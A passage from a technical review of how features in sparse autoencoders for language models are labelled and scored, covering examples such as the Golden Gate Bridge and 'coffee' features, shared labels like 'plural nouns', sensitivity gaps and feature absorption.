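Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real feature from their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker activations also occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

To measure this, they drew roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from the text used to train the dictionary. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then rated how well the description matched each one:

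| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the passage, or related but not near the activating words |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating words |

The researchers plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation strength, and did the same for features labelled brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The strongest activations all matched the descriptions well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may match its description less well.

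The weak activations were often related to the label. The transit feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It also fires weakly on repair instructions about which through-hole to use for a part. A label such as "ways of getting through or across something" would cover both, but it would be much too broad for the strong activations.

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lower ratings, with different consequences for the label. If activation strength represents the model's confidence that the concept is present, the narrow label is correct. If the feature responds strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, the label should mention both. If the autoencoder separates features imperfectly, or similar directions interfere with one another, some weak activations are just noise. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way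 that shows up only at low strengths.

The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right, but Templeton and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much about the weakest activations. Setting them to zero can improve the ratings without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse, and the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. When they raised the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the narrow label for someone who wants to know what the feature does at full strength. This evidence is less useful to an auditor who counts every passage on which the feature fires, because many of those activations may be weak.

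The rubric tests only coverage, so it can show that a label is too narrow but not that it is too broad. The label "landmark" would probably have received better ratings than "Golden Gate Bridge" on a weakly activating passage about Alcatraz.

Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature fires on every text that matches its label, because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias and a feature may represent something more specific than its label suggests. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly on each sentence and had the highest average activation of any feature. This rules out "the bridge's English name" as a label. But these sentences all name and define the bridge,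 so they don't show whether the feature fires on a passing or indirect reference.

### Top examples or the whole range

One possible remedy is to show the labeller weak activations as well as strong ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared these approaches on more than 500 features. Labels written from the top examples were more concise and specific, but they lost more accuracy on weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range held up better there, though some were too broad to be useful. The paper gives an example of each problem, with scores for detection (choosing activating texts) and fuzzing (checking marked words):

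| Feature | Examples shown | Label, shortened | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest | things that separate or protect | 74% | 80% |
| Buffers | Whole range | buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 93% | 95% |
| Food | Strongest | food and events involving food, often leftovers | 89% | 89% |
| Food | Whole range | words near prepositions, articles and terms of possession or quantity | 54% | 57% |

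The first feature may respond to the letters "buff", which a labeller would miss if the strongest examples were all about buffers. For the food feature, the strongest examples showed a clear pattern that the weaker ones hid. Including weaker examples can therefore make a label more or less accurate, depending on the feature.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined how often automatic labels fail, using the first 50 of about 16,000 features in an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels through Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labelling software.

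They wanted a label to cover most of a feature's activations, have clear limits, survive attempts to break it, mention any clear effect on the model's output and fit into one or two short sentences. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels were faulty:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described inputs, although the feature was better described by its effect on the output.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements".
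- Two were wrong. One described "short substrings", but the feature fired on tokens ending in "u".

Seven of the 50 labels had the wrong breadth, but with so few features, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of what each feature responds to.

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the breadth faults to relying on the strongest examples and giving too little attention to weak activations and to texts that don't activate the feature. They report that activations below the top range make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier. They therefore built a language model agent that could sample weak activations, write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels using Neuronpedia's tools. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that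 all three methods labelled. The embedding score measures how much closer a label is in meaning to activating texts than to other texts, without using a language model as a judge.

| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

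The experts had the best average on only one of the 27 features. But Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better by their five criteria, because these labels cover special cases and state their limits.

### The feature for "so far"

Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and this label scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which scored 59%, also included "thus far" and "to date", and specified that the feature fires on the words "so", "thus" and "to" within these phrases.

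Such a large drop is surprising because the fuller label covers everything the short one does. If the judge saw 100 activating texts and 100 others, as in EleutherAI's comparison of labelling methods, it made 5 mistakes with the short label and 82 with the fuller one. A judge applying both labels literally could make extra mistakes with the fuller label only on non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". At least 77 of the 100 non-activating texts would have to contain one of these phrases, which is practically impossible in a random sample.

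The judge must therefore have misapplied at least one of the labels, most likely the longer one. It may have accepted any text containing "to". It would then have been right about nearly all the activating texts and wrong about most of the others, so its score would have been not far above 50%.

This doesn't prove that the fuller label is correct. If "thus far" and "to date" appeared in 3 of the 100 activating texts, a perfect judge would score the fuller label only 1.5 percentage points higher than the short one. A direct test would be to write sentences with each phrase and record the feature's activation. If the feature fires weakly on "thus far" and strongly on "so far", the choice of label again depends on the threshold.

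### Why the human labels scored lower

The "so far" case suggests that the scorer can't reliably apply labels with qualifications. The embedding scores also suggest this, because the experts' labels scored within two percentage points of the other methods when no judge had to interpret them. However, embedding similarity mostly depends on the general topic, so it may not reflect whether a qualification is right.

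Other evidence suggests that the judges usually work reasonably well. In EleutherAI's study, people rated 81 labels against texts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores. Human-written labels in that study scored about as well as automatic ones. A judge may therefore work well on ordinary labels but fail on the long, qualified ones that Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria encouraged.

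Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no clean boundary, which would limit the score of any short label. Delphi's average score was 89.5% for features with at least half of their total activation on a single token, but 76.2% for those where no token accounted for even a tenth. A feature may also leave out an arbitrary part of a class. For example, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that seems to fire on words beginning with "sta" except "state".

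Unclear boundaries can explain why scores are low for some features, but not why people scored lower than Delphi on the same features. People scored about 20 percentage points lower on the features concentrated on one token and 17 points lower on the most diffuse ones. If unclear boundaries were the main cause, the difference should be larger for the diffuse features. The comparison is rough because each group has only five features.

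Kim and colleagues provide more evidence that the features themselves are often the problem. They had three experts each categorise 85 to 106 features of the larger model Gemma 2 9B, using 20 examples from across each feature's activation range and three automatic explanations. A classifier then extended the experts' judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. The experts judged 61 times that a feature fired on texts with no coherent pattern, and 20 times that the explanations had missed a pattern.

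In a reference set of 233 features, 58% of the incoherent ones met the standard for a good explanation under a rule based only on automatic scores. The rule was lenient because it required an average score of only 0.35, and guessing would give 0.5. One of the researchers also produced the reference labels with a language model, so they aren't independent ground truth. Some of the apparently incoherent features may respond to several things or be better described by their outputs, and the experts couldn't enter their own sentences to check.

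The human labels may also have been wrong. One of them described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways and scored 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate in manual tests. But people who write their own test sentences may choose ones that fit their idea of the feature, and the feature may respond differently to ordinary text. Delphi's labels may also have had an advantage because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored them.

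*Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that features can also seem uninterpretable because labellers usually get only one attempt. Its agents revise their explanations after running experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could do this too, but it didn't beat Delphi, possibly because of how it used its attempts. On one feature, it tested four theories and then used 45 attempts to reword the label, for a gain of about 2%.

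Two tests with human readers would help distinguish between these explanations. In one, people who didn't write the labels would use them to sort unseen texts into activating and non-activating. In the other, readers would sort the same texts after seeing many activating examples but no label. The texts should come from the whole activation range and include near-miss counterexamples.

| Main cause of the low score | Readers given the human label | Readers given only examples |
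|---|---|---|
| The scorer misapplies the label | Accurate | Accurate |
| The feature has no clean boundary | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| The human label is wrong | Inaccurate | Accurate |

The cause could differ from feature to feature, so 27 might be too few to show which cause is most common. For the "so far" feature, a text search could replace the readers in the first test, because its label lists exact phrases.

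### Features described by their outputs

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their effect on what the model writes next. An expert described one of these features as anticipating a next word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Detection tests whether a label predicts which texts activate the feature, so correctly describing the output does little to raise the score.

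EleutherAI describes another such feature in Gemma 2 9B. It promotes words about reputation, but its inputs have no simple pattern, like those of the earlier feature that promotes "her" and "she". A label such as "reputation" looks too narrow for the inputs but may have the right breadth for the outputs.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to write such labels:

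- Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives a score for every token, and a language model describes the 50 highest and 50 lowest.
- Token change raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and measures how the score of each possible next token changes. A language model describes the 20 tokens with the largest increases and the 20 with the largest decreases.

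One of their features fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes words about war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Both "business competition" and "war" can be correct labels, because the first describes the feature's inputs and the second describes its outputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input descriptions with vocabulary projections for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. They considered only descriptions that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs.

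| How the two descriptions are related | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

For nearly a quarter of these features, then, the right breadth depends on whether the label describes inputs or outputs. Coverage and precision apply to outputs too, but there we compare the label with the words the feature promotes. Suppose a feature promotes "application" and "applicant" but not "interview" or "salary". The output label "job hunting" would then be too broad, even if every activating text were about looking for a job.

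Their test of output labels is the steering test described earlier, in which a judge matches a label to one of three sets of text. It is not well suited to finding this kind of error. If the labelled feature promotes words about war, "conflict" would probably work as well as "war", because the random features used for comparison are unlikely to promote words about any kind of conflict. A stricter test would use comparison features that promote words about arguments or rivalry. Output labels did better than input labels on the steering test, often by a wide margin, but worse on a test of which inputs activate the feature. Combining both sources usually gave the best results.

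Output descriptions can also label features with no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 1,850 features that had not fired on any text in Neuronpedia's collection. Using prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses, they activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activity and 9% of those from another part of each layer.

### Coffee and coffins

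Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat parts of Anthropic's study. They chose a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", wrote sentences to match each level of the rubric, and measured the feature's activation on them. Activation rose steadily from the unrelated sentences to those directly about coffee. Anthropic had started from activations and then rated the text. Starting from the text instead provides some evidence about precision, but only for a small set of sentences. In a longer passage about coffee, the feature didn't fire on "ristretto", "portafilter" or "crema".

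A feature in a later layer had the label "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". With the feature's activation lowered, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" when continuing a sentence about a funeral. This change supports the broader description based on letters. A feature labelled as about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on exposure in photography.

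Sampling from the whole activation range might not have revealed that the feature fires on "coffin". If "coffee" is 50 times as common as "coffin" and the feature fires on both, a random sample of 20 activating texts has about a two-thirds chance of not including "coffin". A researcher who suspects that spelling matters can test "coffin" directly.

Labels can also describe the wrong part of a phrase. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". It didn't fire on "coffee" alone. Wine and coffee are probably in the label only because they are common things to drink, and adding more drinks wouldn't correct it.

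Ronge and colleagues present these features as warnings and don't estimate how common such errors are. They also found features that fire on more than 90% of all tokens. One of these, labelled as about climate change, fires on almost 97%. Its label could still fit the strongest activations, but it can't describe when the feature fires.

Even a threshold set as a share of the maximum activation can mislead. Some features in Llama 3.1 8B respond most strongly to the marker at the start of every text, sometimes far more strongly than to ordinary words. If a researcher includes that marker when finding the maximum and counts only activations above half that maximum, no ordinary word may pass. Leaving the marker out could produce a completely different set of examples, and so a different label.

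## "Plural nouns": one label shared by 101 features

The tests described so far compare a label with one feature at a time. A label can do well on them and still describe many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The features come from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, an even smaller language model. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. These are some of the most common labels:

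| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
| plural subjects | 18 | 5 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 12. McCann says in the text that "plural nouns" spans 18 layers, but the caption to these figures counts sites.

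Each label covers about three features on average, and more than half of the labels apply to only one feature. But so many features are in large groups that the label of a randomly chosen feature covers more than 20 features on average. The percentages may be slightly off, because McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and removes one duplicate, which should leave 746, not 722.

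### Why so many labels concern plurals

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote these labels for *Sparse Feature Circuits* while studying how the two models choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The girls that the teacher sees", for example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". To find the features behind this choice, they estimated how much the relative probability of the two verbs would change if a feature's activation were replaced with its activation on a matching sentence about one girl. They then labelled the features with the largest effects. The labels "she" and "he" probably come from a second task, predicting people's professions from their biographies.

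Features chosen this way are much more likely than others to respond to plural nouns, so the count of 101 does not show how common the label would be in a random sample. The Gemma dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used contain about 1.3 million features, most of which nobody has labelled by hand.

Other people might also have written different labels. In a separate part of the study, machine learning researchers described features of Pythia. They often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

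### How far a label narrows the choice

McCann measures the problem in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one feature among eight takes three bits. If N is the number of features and n is the number that share a given label, the labels provide

information = log₂ N − sum over labels of (n ÷ N) × log₂ n

The part after the minus sign is the average uncertainty that remains once we know a feature's label. Suppose four of eight features have the label "plural nouns", two have "singular verbs", one has "she" and one has "he":

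| Label | Share of features | Bits still missing | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4/8 | 2 | 1 |
| singular verbs | 2/8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "she" | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| "he" | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

On average, 1.25 bits are still missing, so the labels provide 1.75 of the 3 bits.

Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits, or about a third. Measured separately, the labels provide 81% of the bits for Pythia and 62% for Gemma. McCann attributes the difference largely to the many closely related features that the experts labelled in Gemma.

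The measure counts labels as the same only if their wording matches exactly, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" are three different labels, although they seem to mean the same thing. It also does not measure whether a label is correct, and a unique serial number for each feature would provide all 9.50 bits without describing anything.

### Why a detection score misses the problem

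A detection score depends on a feature's label and on the texts that make the feature fire. No other feature enters the calculation, so the score cannot show whether the same label would fit another feature just as well. It follows directly, as McCann proves, that two features with the same label and the same activating texts must get the same score. This is not a reason to change the label, because no description of the inputs could distinguish two such features.

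The more important case is two features that fire on slightly different texts. Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection contain plural nouns, and two features each fire on 900 of them and on nothing else. "Plural nouns" fits both features very well, with a precision of 90% and a coverage of 100%. But each feature may fire on 100 texts where the other does not, and the label is too general to distinguish them.

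Two features can differ only so much when one label fits both this well. In the example, they must share at least 800 texts. If each fired on only 600 of the 1,000 texts, they might share as few as 200, but the label's precision would then fall to 60%. Testing each feature thoroughly would therefore reveal the worst cases, without comparing features to each other.

Even an ordinary detection test might catch some of these overly broad labels. Many random texts contain a plural noun, so if a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, a judge relying on the label "plural nouns" will wrongly accept many non-activating texts. As with the "stop" feature, the test is much weaker when few random texts contain what the label describes.

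### A test between similar features

McCann proposes a discrimination score, which measures whether a label separates a feature from the features most like it:

1. Record which texts in a large collection make each feature fire.
2. For the feature under test, find the k others whose activating texts overlap most with its own, as measured by IoU.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
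4. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the text that really activates the feature.

Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra exercises and its neighbour on plural nouns in scientific articles. A pair of texts might be "Find the roots of both equations" and "The cells absorbed the dyes". The label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either text, but "plural nouns in algebra" does.

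McCann expects a label that fits both features to score about 0.5. But the published formula counts only pairs in which one probability is strictly higher. If the judge gives both texts a probability of 0.95, the pair counts as a failure, and a label with many such ties could score close to 0. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this.

Nested features are a bigger difficulty. If one feature fires on all plural nouns and another only on plural nouns in algebra, no text activates the algebra feature alone, so there are no texts to draw for it in step 3. A researcher could instead compare texts that activate both features with texts that activate only the general one, which would serve as near-miss counterexamples for the algebra feature.

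McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That seems too high, since 32 pairs require 64 judgements and EleutherAI's detection test already uses 70 texts per feature. A sample of 32 pairs is also small. If a label gives no help, the score would have a standard error of about 0.09 and could easily reach 0.6 by chance.

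The result may also depend on how the researcher chooses the neighbours. McCann conjectures that labels would rank in much the same way whether similarity is measured by activating texts or by direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, which proves that two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when the autoencoders rebuild the model's activity perfectly. Such extreme cases may be rare in real dictionaries, but the two measures can select different neighbours.

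McCann did not run this test on any features. The paper also proposes a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to 0.009, whether or not the label was right. A perfect label shared by two features would get 0.5, the same as an unshared label that does no better than guessing. Appending a different number to each copy of a label would remove the penalty.

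### When features deserve the same label

A shared label is too broad only if the features fire on different inputs. The experts' notes suggest that some of the "plural nouns" features do. One note mentions "algebra contexts", another mentions "multiple languages", and a third describes a feature that fires mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, though this pattern may be spurious. But only 70 of the 722 features have notes, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Some notes describe outputs instead, such as whether a feature promotes "are" or "were". Two features with different outputs can still share an accurate description of their inputs.

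Some of the sharing probably comes from similar features in different layers. Of the 106 labels that cover more than one feature, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann argues that these features must be distinct because each autoencoder is trained on one layer. They are distinct parts of the model, but several layers may carry the same information about a word. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Oesterle et al., 2024) linked features across layers and found groups with similar meanings that seemed to add no new information. If the features in such a group fire on the same inputs, giving each a different label would make the labels worse.

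Copies in different layers can't fully explain why so many features share a label. If the 101 "plural nouns" features occupy only 18 sites, each site has more than five on average. All ten "she" features occupy a single site. Features that share both a label and a site would be the best ones for McCann's test, because they can't be copies of one another in different layers.

Features in the same dictionary can also be near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang point out that if a dictionary has more features than concepts, some features must stay unused or several must represent the same concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the features of image models in a hierarchy. For CLIP, about 1,700 features had an IoU above 0.5 with their closest sibling, and the paper reports that very similar features are hard to distinguish automatically from redundant ones.

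A low discrimination score would therefore be ambiguous. The label may omit a real difference, or the two features may differ only in whether a few weak activations cross the firing threshold. The previous section's sorting test, which uses no labels, would help distinguish these cases when run on texts that activate only one of the two features.

### Labels written by language models

McCann expects language models to produce even more shared labels than experts do, because the models write short phrases, which researchers select by detection score. The paper doesn't test this, and counting exact matches would probably miss most of the sharing. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic descriptions mention coffee, but only three have exactly the same description, "references to coffee". Those three are in different layers and respond differently to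 the same text about coffee, so identical wording doesn't show that features are copies.

They also compared five coffee features from one dictionary. For each feature's description, they chose ten terms that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the descriptions distinguished the features, each set of terms would activate its own feature most. This happened for only two of the five sets, and chance would give one. Some of the terms may have been poor choices, but the result suggests that labels can differ in wording without distinguishing the features.

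Two features in a later layer show what a better label might add. One is described as "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and the other as "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices". Both fire on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the second also fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Neither description includes this difference, though it would be easy to state.

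*SAEExplainer* compares 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B by the similarity of their directions and of their labels' meanings. Features with dissimilar directions had similar labels at a rate of 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with *SAEExplainer*'s, so the choice of labeller matters a great deal. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature "technical terms related to web development and design", while *SAEExplainer*'s label mentioned HTML and CSS elements for styling and layout. *SAEExplainer*'s rates can't be compared with McCann's 82.1%, which counts identical labels in a set of closely related features.

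Some of the sharing may come from how an explainer works. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe a feature from its direction and layer number. Removing the layer number or giving a wrong one left about three quarters of the words and word pieces in the descriptions unchanged. An explainer like this will tend to give the same label to similar directions in different layers, even if the features fire on different inputs.

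### When a shared label is good enough

Marks and colleagues used features without distinguishing each one from its neighbours. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They examined 67 Pythia features that influenced the classifier, judged 55 irrelevant to the person's profession and set those to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%. For this purpose, "she" is a good enough label even if ten features share it, because the researchers only need to know that a feature concerns gender. But a claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb could refer to any of 101 features, and another researcher would need the feature's number and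 layer to check it.

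## General features with gaps left by more specific ones

A label can name the right kind of input and still have low precision if the feature fires on only some inputs of that kind. Suppose a feature fires on texts about every branch of mathematics except algebra. "Maths" is too broad, "geometry" is too narrow, and no common word means "all of maths except algebra". Rewording the label would help only a little, because the difficulty comes from the gap in what the feature fires on.

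### Features that miss texts like their own examples

Tian and colleagues estimated how common such gaps are, using the label-free test described earlier. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and kept 15 short snippets that activated it, ten with the strongest activations and five from a sample that favoured stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activated it.

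They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was 0.24, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature has no gaps.

Ten texts give a rough estimate for any one feature. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Its chance of firing on two or fewer is below 1 in 500, so the 23 worst cases are hard to explain by chance.

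The language model might also have written poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
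| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The texts that did not activate a feature therefore looked almost as typical as those that did. The researchers did at least some of the rating themselves, but the blinding limits how much their expectations could influence it.

The 6% figure doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because only 2,061 of the 10,000 features the researchers sampled passed their two filters. A feature needed at least 15 activating snippets in the 2 million tokens, which removed rare features. It also had to activate on at least 90% of the shortened snippets, which removed many features that depend on a long context.

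Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of about a million. The filter removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one, so the averages come from differently selected groups. If the removed features have more gaps than the others, the true fall is steeper, but nobody has measured this. The trend still held after the researchers controlled for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tested at smaller sizes.

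### The "starts with S" feature

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identify feature absorption as one cause of these gaps. A general feature fails to activate on certain cases because a more specific feature activates instead. They studied this using the first letters of words, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S.

Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a single direction in the model's internal activity. They then found the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe.

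In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, the match for S was feature 6510, with an F1-score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

Feature 1085 also supplies the information about the first letter. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

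A labeller who looks only at activating examples can't discover this gap, because "short" never appears among them. The label "starts with S" would also do well on any test of coverage. The feature mentioned earlier that fires on words beginning with "sta" except "state" shows the same pattern. To confirm absorption there, a researcher would need to find another feature that fires on "state" and supplies the missing direction.

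Chanin and colleagues measured how often absorption occurs by looking for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted such a token as a case of absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and its direction was similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

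Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several specific features act together or the general feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

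The right breadth for a label can also change with the autoencoder's settings, even when the language model stays the same. In dictionaries with few features active at once, the letter features tended to have high coverage and low precision, so a label such as "starts with S" would be too broad. In dictionaries with many active features, coverage tended to be low and precision high, so the same label would be too narrow. (Chanin and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat each feature as a detector for its letter.)

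### Why the sparsity penalty silences the general feature

Suppose a model represents maths with a direction m and adds a second direction a when the topic is algebra. The two directions are perpendicular, and each has length 1. A geometry text then produces the activity m, and an algebra text produces m + a. An autoencoder could represent both texts exactly in either of these ways:

| Features in the dictionary | Active on geometry | Active on algebra |
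|---|---|---|
| "maths" = m, "algebra" = a | "maths" | "maths" and "algebra" |
| "maths" = m, "algebra" = m + a | "maths" | "algebra" |

The second dictionary needs only one active feature for an algebra text, because its "algebra" feature already includes the maths direction. Training penalises activation, so it favours this dictionary, whose "maths" feature does not activate on algebra texts.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training also rewards every step towards this outcome. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On an algebra text, the "algebra" feature has the direction a + δm and fires with strength 1, while "maths" fires with strength 1 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ:

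(1 − δ)m + (a + δm) = m + a

If a share p of texts concerns algebra and a share q concerns other maths, the average total activation is

p(2 − δ) + q

For p = 5% and q = 20%, the penalty falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Many autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1. Because m + a has length √2, the "algebra" feature in these autoencoders must fire with strength √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 for two separate features.

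A small simulation by Chanin and colleagues gave the same result. They trained an autoencoder on sums of four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the autoencoder's learned version of the general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

The gap was only partial when the strength of the general property varied. With both properties at full strength, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it didn't fire at all when the general property weakened to 0.75. Whether such a feature has a gap depends on the firing threshold, so a label like "maths, but only weakly on algebra" would be more accurate than "maths" or "maths except algebra".

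Gaps left by more specific features are easier to look for than random ones, since another feature should fire in each gap. A researcher could collect maths texts on which the "maths" feature does not fire and see which features do. The researcher would then use those features together with the general one to detect maths reliably.

### How one base64 feature became three

A larger dictionary can also replace a general feature entirely. Bricken and colleagues found an example of this feature splitting with base64, which writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature appeared to fire on all base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096 features for the same model, three features covered roughly the same text, with one firing mainly on letters and another mainly on digits.

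The third feature had no obvious rule at first. One clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that activated each of the three features most, and only the third feature's strings contained ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters.

Splitting and absorption have different effects on a label. In the maths example, they would lead to these active features:

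| Text | Small dictionary | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | "maths" | "algebra" | "algebra" |
| Geometry | "maths" | "geometry" | "maths" |
| Statistics | "maths" | "statistics" | "maths" |

When a feature splits, each resulting feature has a natural narrow label. The error from absorption is harder to notice because the old label still looks right for most inputs. Chanin and colleagues consider ordinary splitting fairly harmless. In one dictionary, they found separate features for tokens starting with "L" and "l", which could be more or less useful than a single feature for both, depending on the task.

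The third base64 feature also suggests a weakness in the sensitivity test. A language model imitating the feature's examples might write strings that look like base64 but don't decode to text. The feature wouldn't fire on them, but a human rater would probably find them indistinguishable from the real examples. The feature would then score low on sensitivity even though it follows a precise rule. Some of the low scores that Tian and colleagues found may therefore come from rules that both the language model and the raters missed. In those cases a better label would solve the problem.

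### No single correct dictionary size

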